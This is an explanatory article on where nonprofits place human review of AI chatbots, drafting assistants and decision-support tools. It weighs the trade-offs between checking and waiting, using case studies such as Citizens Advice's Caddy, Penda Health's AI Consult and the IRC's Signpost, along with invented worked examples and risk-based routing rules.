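# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI systems built for nonprofits, and the trade-offs against automation

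## What a human in the loop is, and what nonprofits use it for

A human in the loop is an arrangement in which a person can approve, change or stop an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. Nonprofits ask for one when they commission chatbots, drafting assistants and decision-support tools for debt advice, benefits claims, counselling or aid distribution, where a wrong answer can lead to someone losing a payment or a home. Having a person read every reply uses up some of the time the nonprofit hoped to save by automating, and it makes whoever asked the question wait. As part of the design, the nonprofit and the builder (the firm, agency or in-house team that makes the system) have to agree how much checking to require, of which outputs and by whom.

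Some definitions are narrower. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a guide for aid workers from May 2026, counts only what people do before anyone acts on an output. The wider definition also includes checks on replies already sent. A service that gets more enquiries than its staff can review beforehand may have to rely on these later checks, though they limit harm more often than they prevent it.

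The human's role depends on the kind of system. With a chat system, the service user (the person the nonprofit helps) types a question and the software answers, with no staff involved unless the builder provides for it. AI tutors and tools that guide people to benefits work this way. With decision support, the software drafts or recommends, and an adviser (the staff member or volunteer who deals with the service user) decides what to do with the result. Empower Work, an American nonprofit that offers free coaching by text message to people in difficulty at work, built a decision support system, which Jaime-Alexis Fowler and Taymar Quezada describe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The software reads the live conversation and offers the counsellor a few possible replies, material from a vetted library, and a summary for handovers. The counsellor reviews, edits and decides before any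 message goes out.

Decision support already has a person in the process, but this may not make it safer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an adviser who accepts a recommendation mainly because a system produced it has in effect let the system decide. Builders of decision support therefore have to make sure that the adviser assesses recommendations before sending them. A chat system lacks such a person, so its builder has to add one.

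Engineers also use "human in the loop" to describe people rating or correcting a model's answers so that its builder can adjust the model. These raters never see the reply that a particular service user will receive, so they cannot stop it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes the same distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated in March 2026. Designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before the system produces a decision about anyone. Empower Work's counsellors do both kinds of work. They check the assistant's suggestions and edit them before sending. They also give the suggestions star ratings, which a member of staff reads each week to refine the assistant's instructions, so the ratings improve only later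 suggestions.

### Three positions for the person

The most direct way to put a human in the loop is to have them approve each output. The system holds each draft in a queue until a reviewer, either the adviser or a supervisor, reads it and sends, edits or rejects it. This gives someone a chance to catch every error, but the reviewing work grows in proportion to the number of enquiries.

Under monitoring, the system replies by itself while a person watches the conversations, or waits for an alert, and steps in when something goes wrong. One person can cover far more conversations this way, if she notices trouble in time or the system flags it. The EDPS warns builders that software can register high uncertainty and still carry on unless somebody has built an explicit mechanism for handing over. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that monitoring gives people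 an impossible task, because the organisation installed the machine to do the job better than the person who must now judge its work. Her argument applies only partly to an advice line, because an experienced supervisor can often still tell a good reply from a bad one, but staying alert while little happens is nearly as hard there.

A person who sets rules and reviews totals oversees the system from a greater distance. Before launch, she decides which subjects the system may cover and which sources it may use. After launch, she reviews counts of complaints and corrections, perhaps with a sample of replies, and changes the rules. This can fix a recurring fault, but it doesn't help a service user who has already acted on a bad reply.

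The EDPS regards oversight during live operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. The ICO sets a stricter test for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing housing support. Human involvement counts as meaningful only if it happens before the organisation applies each decision, so spot checks fail the test. An organisation that fails it may still automate, within limits and with legal safeguards. Explaining how to fill in a form is probably not a decision about anyone in the ICO's sense, so the test doesn't determine the human's position for much of what a nonprofit's chat system does.

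### What makes the check real

A person in one of these positions can review the output effectively only if they have the information to judge it, the competence to use that information, enough time, and the authority to reject it.

An invented case shows what happens when each of these is missing. A tenant writes to an advice charity about an eviction notice, and the system drafts a reply telling her that the deadline for challenging it has passed. The draft wrongly counts from the date printed on the notice. The rules in this example count from the day the notice arrived, which she mentioned in an earlier message. A reviewer who sees only the draft cannot know when the notice arrived. A reviewer who sees the whole exchange but has no experience of housing cases does not know that the arrival date matters. A housing specialist with forty drafts waiting and half a minute for each approves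 the fluent draft without noticing the mistake. Another specialist notices it but sends the reply anyway, because her manager has told the team not to hold up replies. In all four cases the tenant gets the wrong deadline, and the charity's records show that a person approved the reply.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for reviewers to get a plain-language explanation of the reasoning behind each output, and for the organisation to define the skills the role requires. It also calls for a maximum workload per shift. The task description should state that reviewers may override the system, and reviewers should be able to stop it altogether without fear of reprisal.

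*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a slightly different list of requirements: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to prevent harm. The EDPS illustrates the need for fitting intentions with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. A nonprofit cannot write good intentions into a specification, but it can decide how to measure reviewers' performance. A target for replies per hour would undo much of what the other requirements achieve.

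Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and little on the screen to help them judge whether a classification was right, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A charity that sorts enquiries by urgency could have all the same problems.

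A reviewer may also check some candidates properly and others only as a formality. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, describes a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but she reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though she made each one with a click. A reviewer who has all four things may still accept a wrong output because she trusts the system, a tendency known as automation bias.

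### What is particular to nonprofits

The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions, and a small charity would struggle to follow it. Under it, two people should independently examine high-stakes decisions. Reviewers should do no other work while reviewing, and should rotate between tasks so that routine does not make them less attentive. *Before your nonprofit automates* (Hayes, 2026) describes organisations where one person may run programmes, communications, fundraising and reporting, with no technology staff and little money for training. Volunteers who work occasional shifts also get less practice. Empower Work first introduced its assistant through a homework reading in the last week of counsellors' training, and many counsellors then forgot during live shifts that it existed. Use rose after the organisation moved the introduction to the middle of the course and added live practice.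 That finding is about using the tool rather than catching its mistakes, but checking drafts is a specific skill too, and is unlikely to need less practice.

When demand exceeds capacity, there is pressure to spend less time on each check. Fowler and Quezada report that with the assistant, counsellors went from handling about two conversations at once to nearly three, and the average time to write a session summary fell by 60%. These are the organisation's own figures, without a comparison group, and the article does not give the number of wrong suggestions counsellors let through. Some of the saved time evidently went into serving more people, which is understandable, but that time cannot also be spent on slower reading. Hayes advises leaders to decide in advance where saved time will go.

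The Humanitarian Leadership Academy overstates the case for checking when it tells aid workers that reviewing a finding always takes less time than they would lose by acting on a flawed one. When most drafts are right and people are queuing, the minutes a reviewer spends on harmless drafts make other people wait longer.

Many service users have nowhere else to go. Unlike a shopper, who can try another retailer, someone who relies on a free advice line may have no second source, so a wrong answer can go uncorrected and a late one can be useless. The ICO similarly notes that a decision that would matter little to most people can be significant for someone at risk. Nonprofits therefore have reason both to check answers more carefully and to reply quickly, which makes the trade-off harder than in most commercial services. Some service users also want human contact, not only a checked text. People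 who write to Empower Work frequently ask whether they are talking to a human.

Donors also have views on human review. Some of Empower Work's donors were most interested in a chatbot that would answer workers without a counsellor, which might have allowed the organisation to project a larger reach in grant proposals, but it declined. Donors in general may be more cautious. Candid, which gathers data on nonprofits, found that 61% of donors thought it important for nonprofits to require human review of AI outputs, while 42% of nonprofit staff said that theirs did. Support for review doesn't necessarily mean that funders will pay for the reviewers' hours.

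### How many nonprofits use AI

The Charity Digital Skills Report, a regular survey of UK charities, drew a record 807 responses in 2026, 570 of them from small charities. BHP's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), an accountancy firm's summary, reports that 79% of the charities use AI in some form, rising to 92% among the larger ones. But 44% take no action to manage AI risks, according to Civil Society's *Trust issues rise as charities' AI adoption continues*. Charity Times' *'Squeezed organisational finances' biggest barrier to charities' digital progress* notes that almost four in five large charities have an AI policy or are developing one, compared with just over a third of small charities.

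Surveys elsewhere show a similar gap between use and planning. The consultancy Bridgespan and NTEN, a network for nonprofit technology staff, surveyed 917 nonprofit leaders and staff around the world, though not all of them answered every question. Bridgespan's *Turning AI Opportunity into Strategy* (2026) reports that more than half use AI to summarise material, but only 8% have a formal plan for introducing it over the next one to two years. A guide from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy reports that 75% of humanitarian practitioners use AI regularly and fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal AI policy, but it gives no sample size.

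Fowler and Quezada repeat a claim that 92% of nonprofits use AI, but they don't name the report behind it. The figure probably comes from the *2026 Nonprofit AI Adoption Report* (2026) by Virtuous, a seller of fundraising software that surveyed 346 nonprofits in December 2025 about their fundraising. If so, it is poor evidence about AI use in advice or counselling.

These surveys count everything from summarising a meeting to answering a tenant as "use", so their percentages are only an upper limit on the share of nonprofits running systems whose output reaches service users. Applicants to Fast Forward, an accelerator for technology nonprofits, provide a narrower indicator. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that 13 of 247 applicants called themselves AI-powered in 2024, and 379 of 782 did in 2026. That is a large change, though organisations that apply to a technology accelerator are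 not typical nonprofits.

### An invented charity for the calculations

Numbers make the trade-off between checking and waiting easier to follow. In this invented example, an advice charity uses a system that drafts a reply to every written enquiry. All the figures are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Written enquiries | 400 a day, arriving evenly over five hours |
| Reviewers | Three supervisors |
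| Time per review | 3 minutes |
| Share of drafts that are wrong | 10% |
| Catch rate (share of wrong drafts shown to reviewers that they correct or reject) | 70% |

On these assumptions, 40 of the day's drafts are wrong. If the supervisors manage to review all 400, they correct or reject 28 of the wrong ones, and the other 12 reach service users. The example assumes that enquiries arrive evenly, but real enquiries bunch together, which makes queues longer. It also uses a single catch rate for all errors, although the same supervisors might stop nearly every wrong telephone number and miss most of the wrong deadlines.

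## Where the check can sit

A nonprofit that requires a human check on the output must also choose who does it and at which step. A supervisor can approve a draft before the adviser sees it, or the adviser can approve it before sending. If the system answers service users directly, it can hand some cases to staff, or staff can read a share of the replies afterwards. The service user can also ask for a person or dispute an answer. One service can combine several of these checks.

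*Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes six ways for staff and a chatbot to share customer enquiries. In two of them, a person writes the replies and the chatbot audits them, during the conversation or later. In another two, the chatbot proposes several options or one finished draft, and a person responds. In the last two, the chatbot replies and a person audits, again during the conversation or later. An organisation can mix these, for example by having people handle high-risk requests and the chatbot handle simple ones.

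Their scheme fits an advice charity imperfectly. It assumes one member of staff per conversation, so it leaves out a supervisor who approves what an adviser is about to say. It also treats approving every reply and stepping in only for exceptions as the same arrangement, although they take very different amounts of staff time. Finally, it omits the service user, who in some systems is the only person checking.

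### A supervisor approves before the adviser sees the draft

The best-documented example from a nonprofit is Caddy, a tool for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of local charities that gives free advice across England and Wales. The branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed it with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government unit. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* describes Caddy's introduction at two centres in Greater Manchester. The first prototype took about four weeks, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy*, a Q&A with the project's Stuart Pearson. The sturdier version took about a year, partly because people were giving up their own time.

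Supervisors were already checking advisers' work before Caddy. A trainee with a difficult case would message a supervisor, who identified the legal issue and suggested what to do. As demand grew, the few experienced supervisors got more questions than they could answer quickly, so service users had to wait. Caddy now does the searching and writes the first draft.

The adviser talks to the service user and types a question into Caddy, which runs inside the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and a language model drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it or adds comments, and approves or rejects it by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser receives an approved answer with any context the supervisor added, but if the draft is rejected, she sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation,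 *Introducing Caddy*. Caddy never contacts the service user, so the adviser explains the answer in her own words.

An experienced supervisor can catch a misread rule, a missing exception or guidance that doesn't apply, but cannot easily tell when the question left out a fact, such as the date an eviction notice arrived. The adviser might notice the omission because she is talking to the tenant, but she has little reason to look for it when the answer is already marked as approved.

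Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. The evaluation was a randomised trial, and UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers used the tool in over 1,000 calls. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts without revision. Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the problem. A government summary, *Caddy*, presents the last result as a greater likelihood of resolving problems, but UKAuthority's wording shows that it was based on advisers' own reports.

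Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four and calls this a 50% drop, though it is 60%. Sky News' *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025) reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. A call also includes listening to the problem and explaining the answer, so an adviser who waits four minutes for Caddy could hardly finish the call in that time. Sky News may have mistaken a response time for the length of a call. The four-minute figure appears in every version, and the government summary defines it as the time taken to generate the answer, validate it and return it to the adviser. A nonprofit can reasonably conclude that a checked answer took about four minutes and that the old way took roughly twice as long or a little more, but not that its calls will be half as long.

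A supervisor's approval of Caddy's drafts is part of the process being tested, so the 80% approval rate is not an independent measure of accuracy. A supervisor may approve a wrong draft or revise a correct one because it lacks local detail. Stanford Law School nevertheless treats the rate as accuracy and concludes that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten.

The size of the gap depends on the catch rate. Suppose supervisors caught 70% of wrong drafts, as in the invented charity, and approved every correct one. If they held back 20% of all drafts, then about 29% of all drafts were wrong, and so were about 11% of the approved answers that advisers received. If supervisors instead caught every wrong draft, and half of the drafts they held back were correct but incomplete, then only 10% of all drafts were wrong. The pilot's figure is compatible with both cases.

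i.AI has reasons for using supervisors in this way. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests judging a tool by letting one person use it while a supervisor checks the output, because senior staff already check junior staff's work like this. The same post concedes that the public sector does not generally measure quality well. An independent measure would need experts to mark the answers without knowing what the supervisor had decided.

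Caddy shortens the supervisor's research, but she remains a bottleneck because she must still approve every answer. Some advisers in the pilot asked to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and the team began exploring this for experienced advisers. Most agencies find it difficult to hire more supervisors. Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle "workforce crisis"* describes a sector that depends heavily on volunteers and needs funded supervision to bring in new trainees.

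At the SCVO session someone asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money better spent on training. Pearson called the check a crucial safeguard, but said the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. Removing the supervisor could also create a legal problem. Organisations that give immigration advice in the UK need accreditation, and Pearson argues that Caddy complies because a supervisor in an accredited organisation validates each response. Without that validation, his argument no longer holds for immigration questions.

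The team also planned a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a fresh review, and that might later support a chatbot for basic legal questions. A supervisor would check each answer once, however many people received it, which would save a great deal of time on common questions. But the system could then match a good answer to the wrong question, or keep using an answer after the rules had changed.

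Citizens Advice had planned to extend Caddy to its whole network during 2025. By July 2026 the tool supported over 40 local offices, with more than 70 others on a waiting list and an ambition to reach all 250, according to i.AI's overview, *Building better frontline services*. i.AI also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like the tool, not the share of drafts that supervisors approve.

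In the Caddy pilot, a supervisor reviewed every response, but i.AI now says the tool sends responses for human checks "when needed". Advisers may have got the self-approval they asked for, or the wording may just be looser. i.AI doesn't explain who decides when a check is needed. A nonprofit copying Caddy should specify which version of the check it means, especially because the published trial results come from the version in which a supervisor reviewed every answer.

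### The adviser approves before sending

When the adviser does the check, she reads and corrects every draft before it goes out, as at Empower Work. The only added delay is her reading time, since no draft waits for a second person. She can also compare the draft with what the service user has just told her, which a supervisor often cannot do.

An adviser consults the system because she is unsure of the answer, so she may not be able to tell whether the draft is right. An experiment by the digital agency dxw and England's Department for Education avoided this problem by giving the assistant to a central team of specialists, who answer questions about policy guidance from generalist regional officers. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* reports that the specialists first commented on the assistant's answers to old queries, then used an improved version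 on live ones for two weeks.

The assistant couldn't answer questions that depended on local circumstances. It saved specialists time searching documents by finding relevant passages of national guidance, which they could then apply to places they knew. On some subjects, it couldn't interpret the guidance accurately enough to help even with that. dxw lists users who can recognise an inaccurate answer among the conditions for success. Specialists can do this, as can experienced advisers within their own field. Most trainees can't, which is a good reason to have a supervisor check the draft before they use it.

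### Form-filling agents

A form-filling agent also relies on the adviser's approval, but she checks a completed application instead of advice. Nava, a public benefit corporation, and Amplifi, a technology nonprofit, built one for benefit applications in California. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* reports on a pilot with about a dozen staff at Riverside County's Children and Families Commission.

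While the caseworker meets the applicant, the agent scans the form and lists the missing information for the caseworker, so that the applicant can start looking for items such as a medical record straight away. It then searches the organisation's databases and benefit systems, fills in the fields, and marks each one it has filled with the reason for using that data. The caseworker corrects any errors, reviews the whole form and approves it for submission.

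This is a better setting for a check than most because the applicant is there to confirm an address or the number of children, and the explanation lets the caseworker trace a value to its source. The check also requires no extra meeting. An earlier version also displayed the agent's processing as it ran, but staff found this distracting in front of an applicant, so the builders hid the details by default and kept them available for those who want them.

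The approval could still turn into a formality. If the agent fills nearly every field, it will also mark nearly every field, and the caseworker won't be able to tell from the marks which fields need the closest check. An outdated income figure from an official database looks as reliable as a current one. The evidence so far is positive comments from staff. Route Fifty doesn't report how many fields were wrong or how many of those errors caseworkers corrected, so it's too early to conclude that the applications are more accurate.

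### When the system checks the adviser

The system can also check a person's work for mistakes. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in Nairobi, has tested this on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to a language model. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore. A safety-critical concern produces a red pop-up that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. She makes every decision and can disagree with a red alert.

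*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, across 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the clinical records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer in every 18 visits), 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so clinicians were apparently learning to avoid mistakes as well as correct them.

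The effect on patients' recovery is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Services whose staff make fewer mistakes also have less to gain. The published figures imply that roughly a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error.

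Penda took several attempts to decide when the check should run. It considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. An earlier version ran only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The current version runs automatically, but too many red alerts would teach clinicians to dismiss them, so Penda had to accept some gaps in patients' histories that the model had rightly flagged.

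A system may also be better at noticing a problem than at solving it. i.AI's Medguard project tested a model on 277 expert-reviewed cases from British primary care. The model detected every known prescribing problem, with false alarms in 17% of patients, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in fewer than half of the cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient's context.

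For an advice charity, the equivalent would be software that reads an adviser's own reply and warns her if she has overlooked a deadline. It would suit services whose advisers are mostly right and work faster without drafts. Meincke and Terwiesch point out that this kind of auditing saves little staff time, because people still write all the replies. When the software misses an error, the adviser sees a green tick, which she may take as confirmation that her reply is correct.

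### The system answers and escalates

Under escalation, the software either replies to the service user or hands the conversation to a member of staff. Most people get an answer at once, but the rest have to wait for a person, possibly until the next morning if the request comes at night.

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) arrived at this placement after starting with pre-send review, in which a person approves every output before it goes out. Its Signpost programme gives people in crises local information through websites and social media and connects them to social workers who answer individual questions. It has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. The IRC says the individual answers made the difference but were hard to provide to more people. In early pilots, AI drafts met quality standards about 75% of the time, and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. Because about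 one draft in four was not good enough to send, the IRC still had a person check every reply first.

Signpost's 75% is not comparable with Caddy's 80%, because Signpost measured drafts against its own quality standards, Caddy's figure counts supervisors' decisions, and the questions were different. The productivity gain is more informative because it shows that drafts can save a good deal of work even when people must review every one and a quarter fall short.

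Before it allowed direct answers, the IRC stopped relying on generic chatbots and built a platform for making agents, each with a defined role, limits on the information it can use and its own safety rules. Its teams wanted agents that recognise their limits, check outputs for safety and respond directly only where they have proved reliable. The IRC also began assessing each use separately, and it monitors every deployment.

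Signpost's development plan for the first months of 2025 lists the work the team thought it needed to do for that decision. The team would classify the kinds of harm a wrong answer could cause, build a risk assessment that runs inside the helpdesk software, and study failures in the pilots to set standards for when the AI should respond and when it should defer to a human moderator. It would then use a "go/no-go" procedure to decide whether a location was ready for direct answers. The plan marks this work as about a third complete, so it is evidence of what the team intended rather than of finished safeguards.

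Signpost's agents have since been piloted in eight countries, mostly to support staff, though in some places they answer users directly. The IRC describes the work as ongoing, and its account does not include an error rate for the direct answers. A nonprofit can follow the same sequence, reviewing everything at first and allowing direct answers only after studying the failures, but it can't yet rely on the IRC's results as evidence of how well this works.

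Escalation can catch only the cases that the system, or a rule the builder wrote, flags for handover. A request that mentions violence or a court date is fairly easy to flag. The wrong eviction deadline is much harder, because nothing about the draft looks uncertain. Meincke and Terwiesch suggest a second chatbot that monitors the conversation and alerts a person. It can follow a single narrow instruction, while the first chatbot must follow many, but the service user has to wait while it reads. How to choose which cases to escalate, including by risk score, is a separate question.

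Better evidence on direct advice may come from the Centre for Homelessness Impact, which is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that assesses someone's housing situation, gives tailored advice and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial measures whether fewer people end up needing the council's help with homelessness, which can't be learned from approval rates or minutes saved.

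### A person samples afterwards

With sampling after sending, the system stores each conversation and a reviewer marks a sample of the replies that have already gone out. A reviewer who finds a mistake can contact the service user and ask the builder to correct the cause. Service users don't have to wait for a review before getting a reply, and the nonprofit can decide in advance how many hours reviewers will work.

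Penda used this method on its earlier version of AI Consult. Its quality team drew 100 cases at random and looked at the patient's record before and after the tool ran, along with the tool's response. Reviewers could see whether the advice was good and what the clinician did with it. They gave 64 responses the top mark of five, 21 a four and 14 a neutral three, and could not assess one case. They found no harmful advice, but in many cases clinicians had ignored correct feedback. Reviewers would have missed this if they had checked only the responses, and it led Penda to redesign how the tool intervened.

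A sample of this size can reveal common faults but provides little information about rare ones. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if 99 cases contain no harmful response, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Penda recorded over 1,000 visits a day and clinicians used that version in about 60% of them, so a rate of 3% would have meant around 18 harmful responses a day. The audit found no evidence of this but could not rule it out.

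Sampling is a weak safeguard for the individual service user. If a supervisor at the invented charity read 20 of the day's 400 replies, she would see on average two of the 40 wrong ones. Signpost planned to widen its coverage by using software to evaluate a share of enquiries automatically, and aimed to cut human evaluation time by 80%. Software can check far more replies than a person can, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them, so people would still have to check some of its evaluations.

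### The service user asks for a person or contests the answer

The last option is to rely on the service user to start the check. If she doubts the reply or finds it unhelpful, she disputes it or asks for a person, and a member of staff then looks at the case. She may know facts that nobody else does, such as when her notice arrived. This takes no staff time until someone asks, but it only works if she has a reason to doubt the answer.

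GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits and other services, leaves most of the checking to the user. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions in two public pilots, and that the service then began opening the assistant to all GOV.UK app users. According to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, the assistant reached 90% accuracy in final testing. It avoids giving direct financial or legal advice when a question depends on someone's circumstances, and it links each answer to the official guidance and encourages users to check it.

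Many people probably won't check an AI's advice before following it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 75% later reported following its advice. The trial did not involve benefits or housing, and following advice is sensible when the advice is good. But the result gives little support to the idea that users will reliably filter out bad advice.

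People say they are cautious about advice from AI. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), by AdviceUK, a membership body of advice organisations, reports a poll of UK adults in which 74% said they would worry about incorrect or misleading advice from AI. If an AI tool contradicted a free advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the tool. That choice is open only to people who have both answers. Someone turned away by an advice service may have only the chatbot's reply and nothing to compare it with. Half of the organisations that responded to AdviceUK's member survey had turned people away in the past year because they lacked capacity.

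The same shortage limits the right to ask for a person. Citizens Advice wants banks, energy companies and other essential services to guarantee a "right to talk to a human". Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports Citizens Advice's finding that, among people who had to deal with such services without a human adviser, 44% had their problem delayed and 14% gave up. These are commercial services, but a charity's chatbot could lose people in the same way. Counts of complaints or requests for a person leave out those who give up, so a low count can mean either that the answers are good or that it is hard to find out how to reach a person.

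### The placements compared

The delays in the table apply when a reviewer is free as soon as the case reaches her. When staff are scarce, supervisor approval and escalation are delayed most, because the service user has to wait until somebody is available. Sampling and contesting do not delay the first reply, but a wrong answer may do harm before anyone reviews it.

| Placement | Errors it can catch | Delay it adds | Typical failure |
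|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves before the adviser sees the draft | Misread rules, missing exceptions, guidance that doesn't apply | Review time plus any queue; about four minutes in all for a checked answer from Caddy | Supervisors become the bottleneck, or lack facts that the adviser left out |
| Adviser approves before sending | Conflicts with what the service user has said; errors in subjects the adviser knows | Her reading time | She approves a fluent draft on a subject she doesn't know |
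| System answers and escalates | Cases that the system or a rule identifies as needing a person | None for most people; a wait for those handed over | A confident wrong answer never reaches a person |
| Person samples afterwards | Recurring faults, and a few individual errors | None before the reply | Most wrong replies fall outside the sample, and the rest have already gone out |
| Service user asks for a person or contests the answer | Errors about her own circumstances, and replies that plainly don't help | None at first; a wait once she asks | She believes the wrong answer, or gives up before finding a person |

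## Choosing which cases a person checks

A nonprofit whose staff cannot read every draft reply has to choose which ones they will read. It first writes fixed rules that send every case of certain kinds to a person, however sure the system is of its answer. The builder then gives each remaining draft a risk score, and reviewers read the drafts that score above a chosen cutoff, called the routing threshold. The rules come first because the score only estimates how likely a draft is to be wrong, and even an unlikely error can lead to someone losing their home.

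### Rating each kind of output by the harm a mistake would do

To write the rules, a charity can sort a few hundred past enquiries by the kind of answer they needed. For each kind, experienced advisers write down the worst mistake the system could plausibly make. They judge how much harm it would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the service user would notice it in time. Someone given the wrong opening hours finds out on arrival, but a tenant given the wrong deadline may find out only when the court rejects her papers.

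The table applies the ratings to an advice charity. Another charity's advisers might rate some rows differently.

| Output | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Would she notice in time? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wasted journey | Yes | Yes, on arrival | System answers |
| "You may qualify for this benefit" | A wasted application | Mostly | Yes, when the benefits office refuses | Risk score decides |
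| "You do not qualify for this benefit" | Months of lost income | Sometimes, if the office backdates claims | Probably not | Always a person |
| Deadline for challenging an eviction | Loss of a home | Rarely | No | Always a person |
| Reply to a message that suggests suicide risk | Death | No | The charity cannot rely on it | Always a person, immediately |

Benefit eligibility takes up two rows because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the system wrongly tells someone she may qualify, she applies and the benefits office turns her down. If it wrongly tells her she doesn't qualify, she never applies, and nobody looks at her case again.

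A person should check the output whenever the harm would be serious and the service user either couldn't undo it or wouldn't notice it in time. This rule is simpler than adding the ratings into a total, which the advisers shouldn't do because a mild rating in one column could offset a terrible one in another.

Real messages mix these categories. Someone asking when the office opens may add that she has a letter from the court, or that she can't go on. The system should therefore route each case by the strictest category that appears anywhere in the message or the draft, and send any message that fits no category to a person.

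When a message suggests suicide risk, the system should immediately send crisis contacts that staff have approved in advance, without waiting for a person to review the reply, and alert someone on duty. At night, there may be nobody on duty. Mediasat's *Vodafone Ukraine builds an AI mental health support bot for Telegram* (2026) describes a bot for #VARTOZHYTY, a Ukrainian support line whose psychologists answer on weekdays from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. When a conversation shows signs of crisis, the bot immediately shares contacts for support services, but it alerts the psychologists only during those hours. Someone who writes at 3 a.m. gets only the contacts, so the nonprofit has to make sure those services are open then.

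*Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment that had no way to alert anyone. It told users this before the session began. If it detected risk, it gave crisis contacts or ended the session.

Rules can also be very simple. The nonprofit Code for America ran a chatbot for GetCalFresh, its service for Californians applying for food benefits. Code for America's *Human-Centered, Machine-Assisted* explains that the bot answered only common questions, such as what to do about a lost benefit card, using templates that staff already relied on. Any reply from the applicant sent the conversation to a member of staff, so the software didn't have to judge whether the applicant was upset or whether the answer had missed the point.

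### Pre-approved answers instead of generated text

A nonprofit can use prewritten answers instead of generated text for some outputs. Staff write and approve a set of answers in advance, as the Caddy team planned to do, and the software picks the best match for each question.

The research organisation IDinsight chose this design for Ask-a-Question, a system for public helplines. In *Why "Ask A Question"?*, IDinsight's chief data scientist, Ravinutala (2024), argues that no cheap system could guarantee error-free generated answers in a field as risky as health. Models have since improved, but their answers are still not guaranteed to be error-free. IDinsight's *How we are using natural language processing to strengthen health information sharing* points out that pre-approved answers also free the help desk for nuanced and urgent cases.

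Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that Ask-a-Question had handled over 880,000 questions from mothers in South Africa by 2025 and matched questions to answers with 83% accuracy. If that rate held throughout, roughly 150,000 questions got a poor match. Many of those mismatches were probably harmless, because a mother who asks about vaccines and receives a page on breastfeeding can see the mistake. A near miss, such as advice for a baby a few months older, is much harder to spot.

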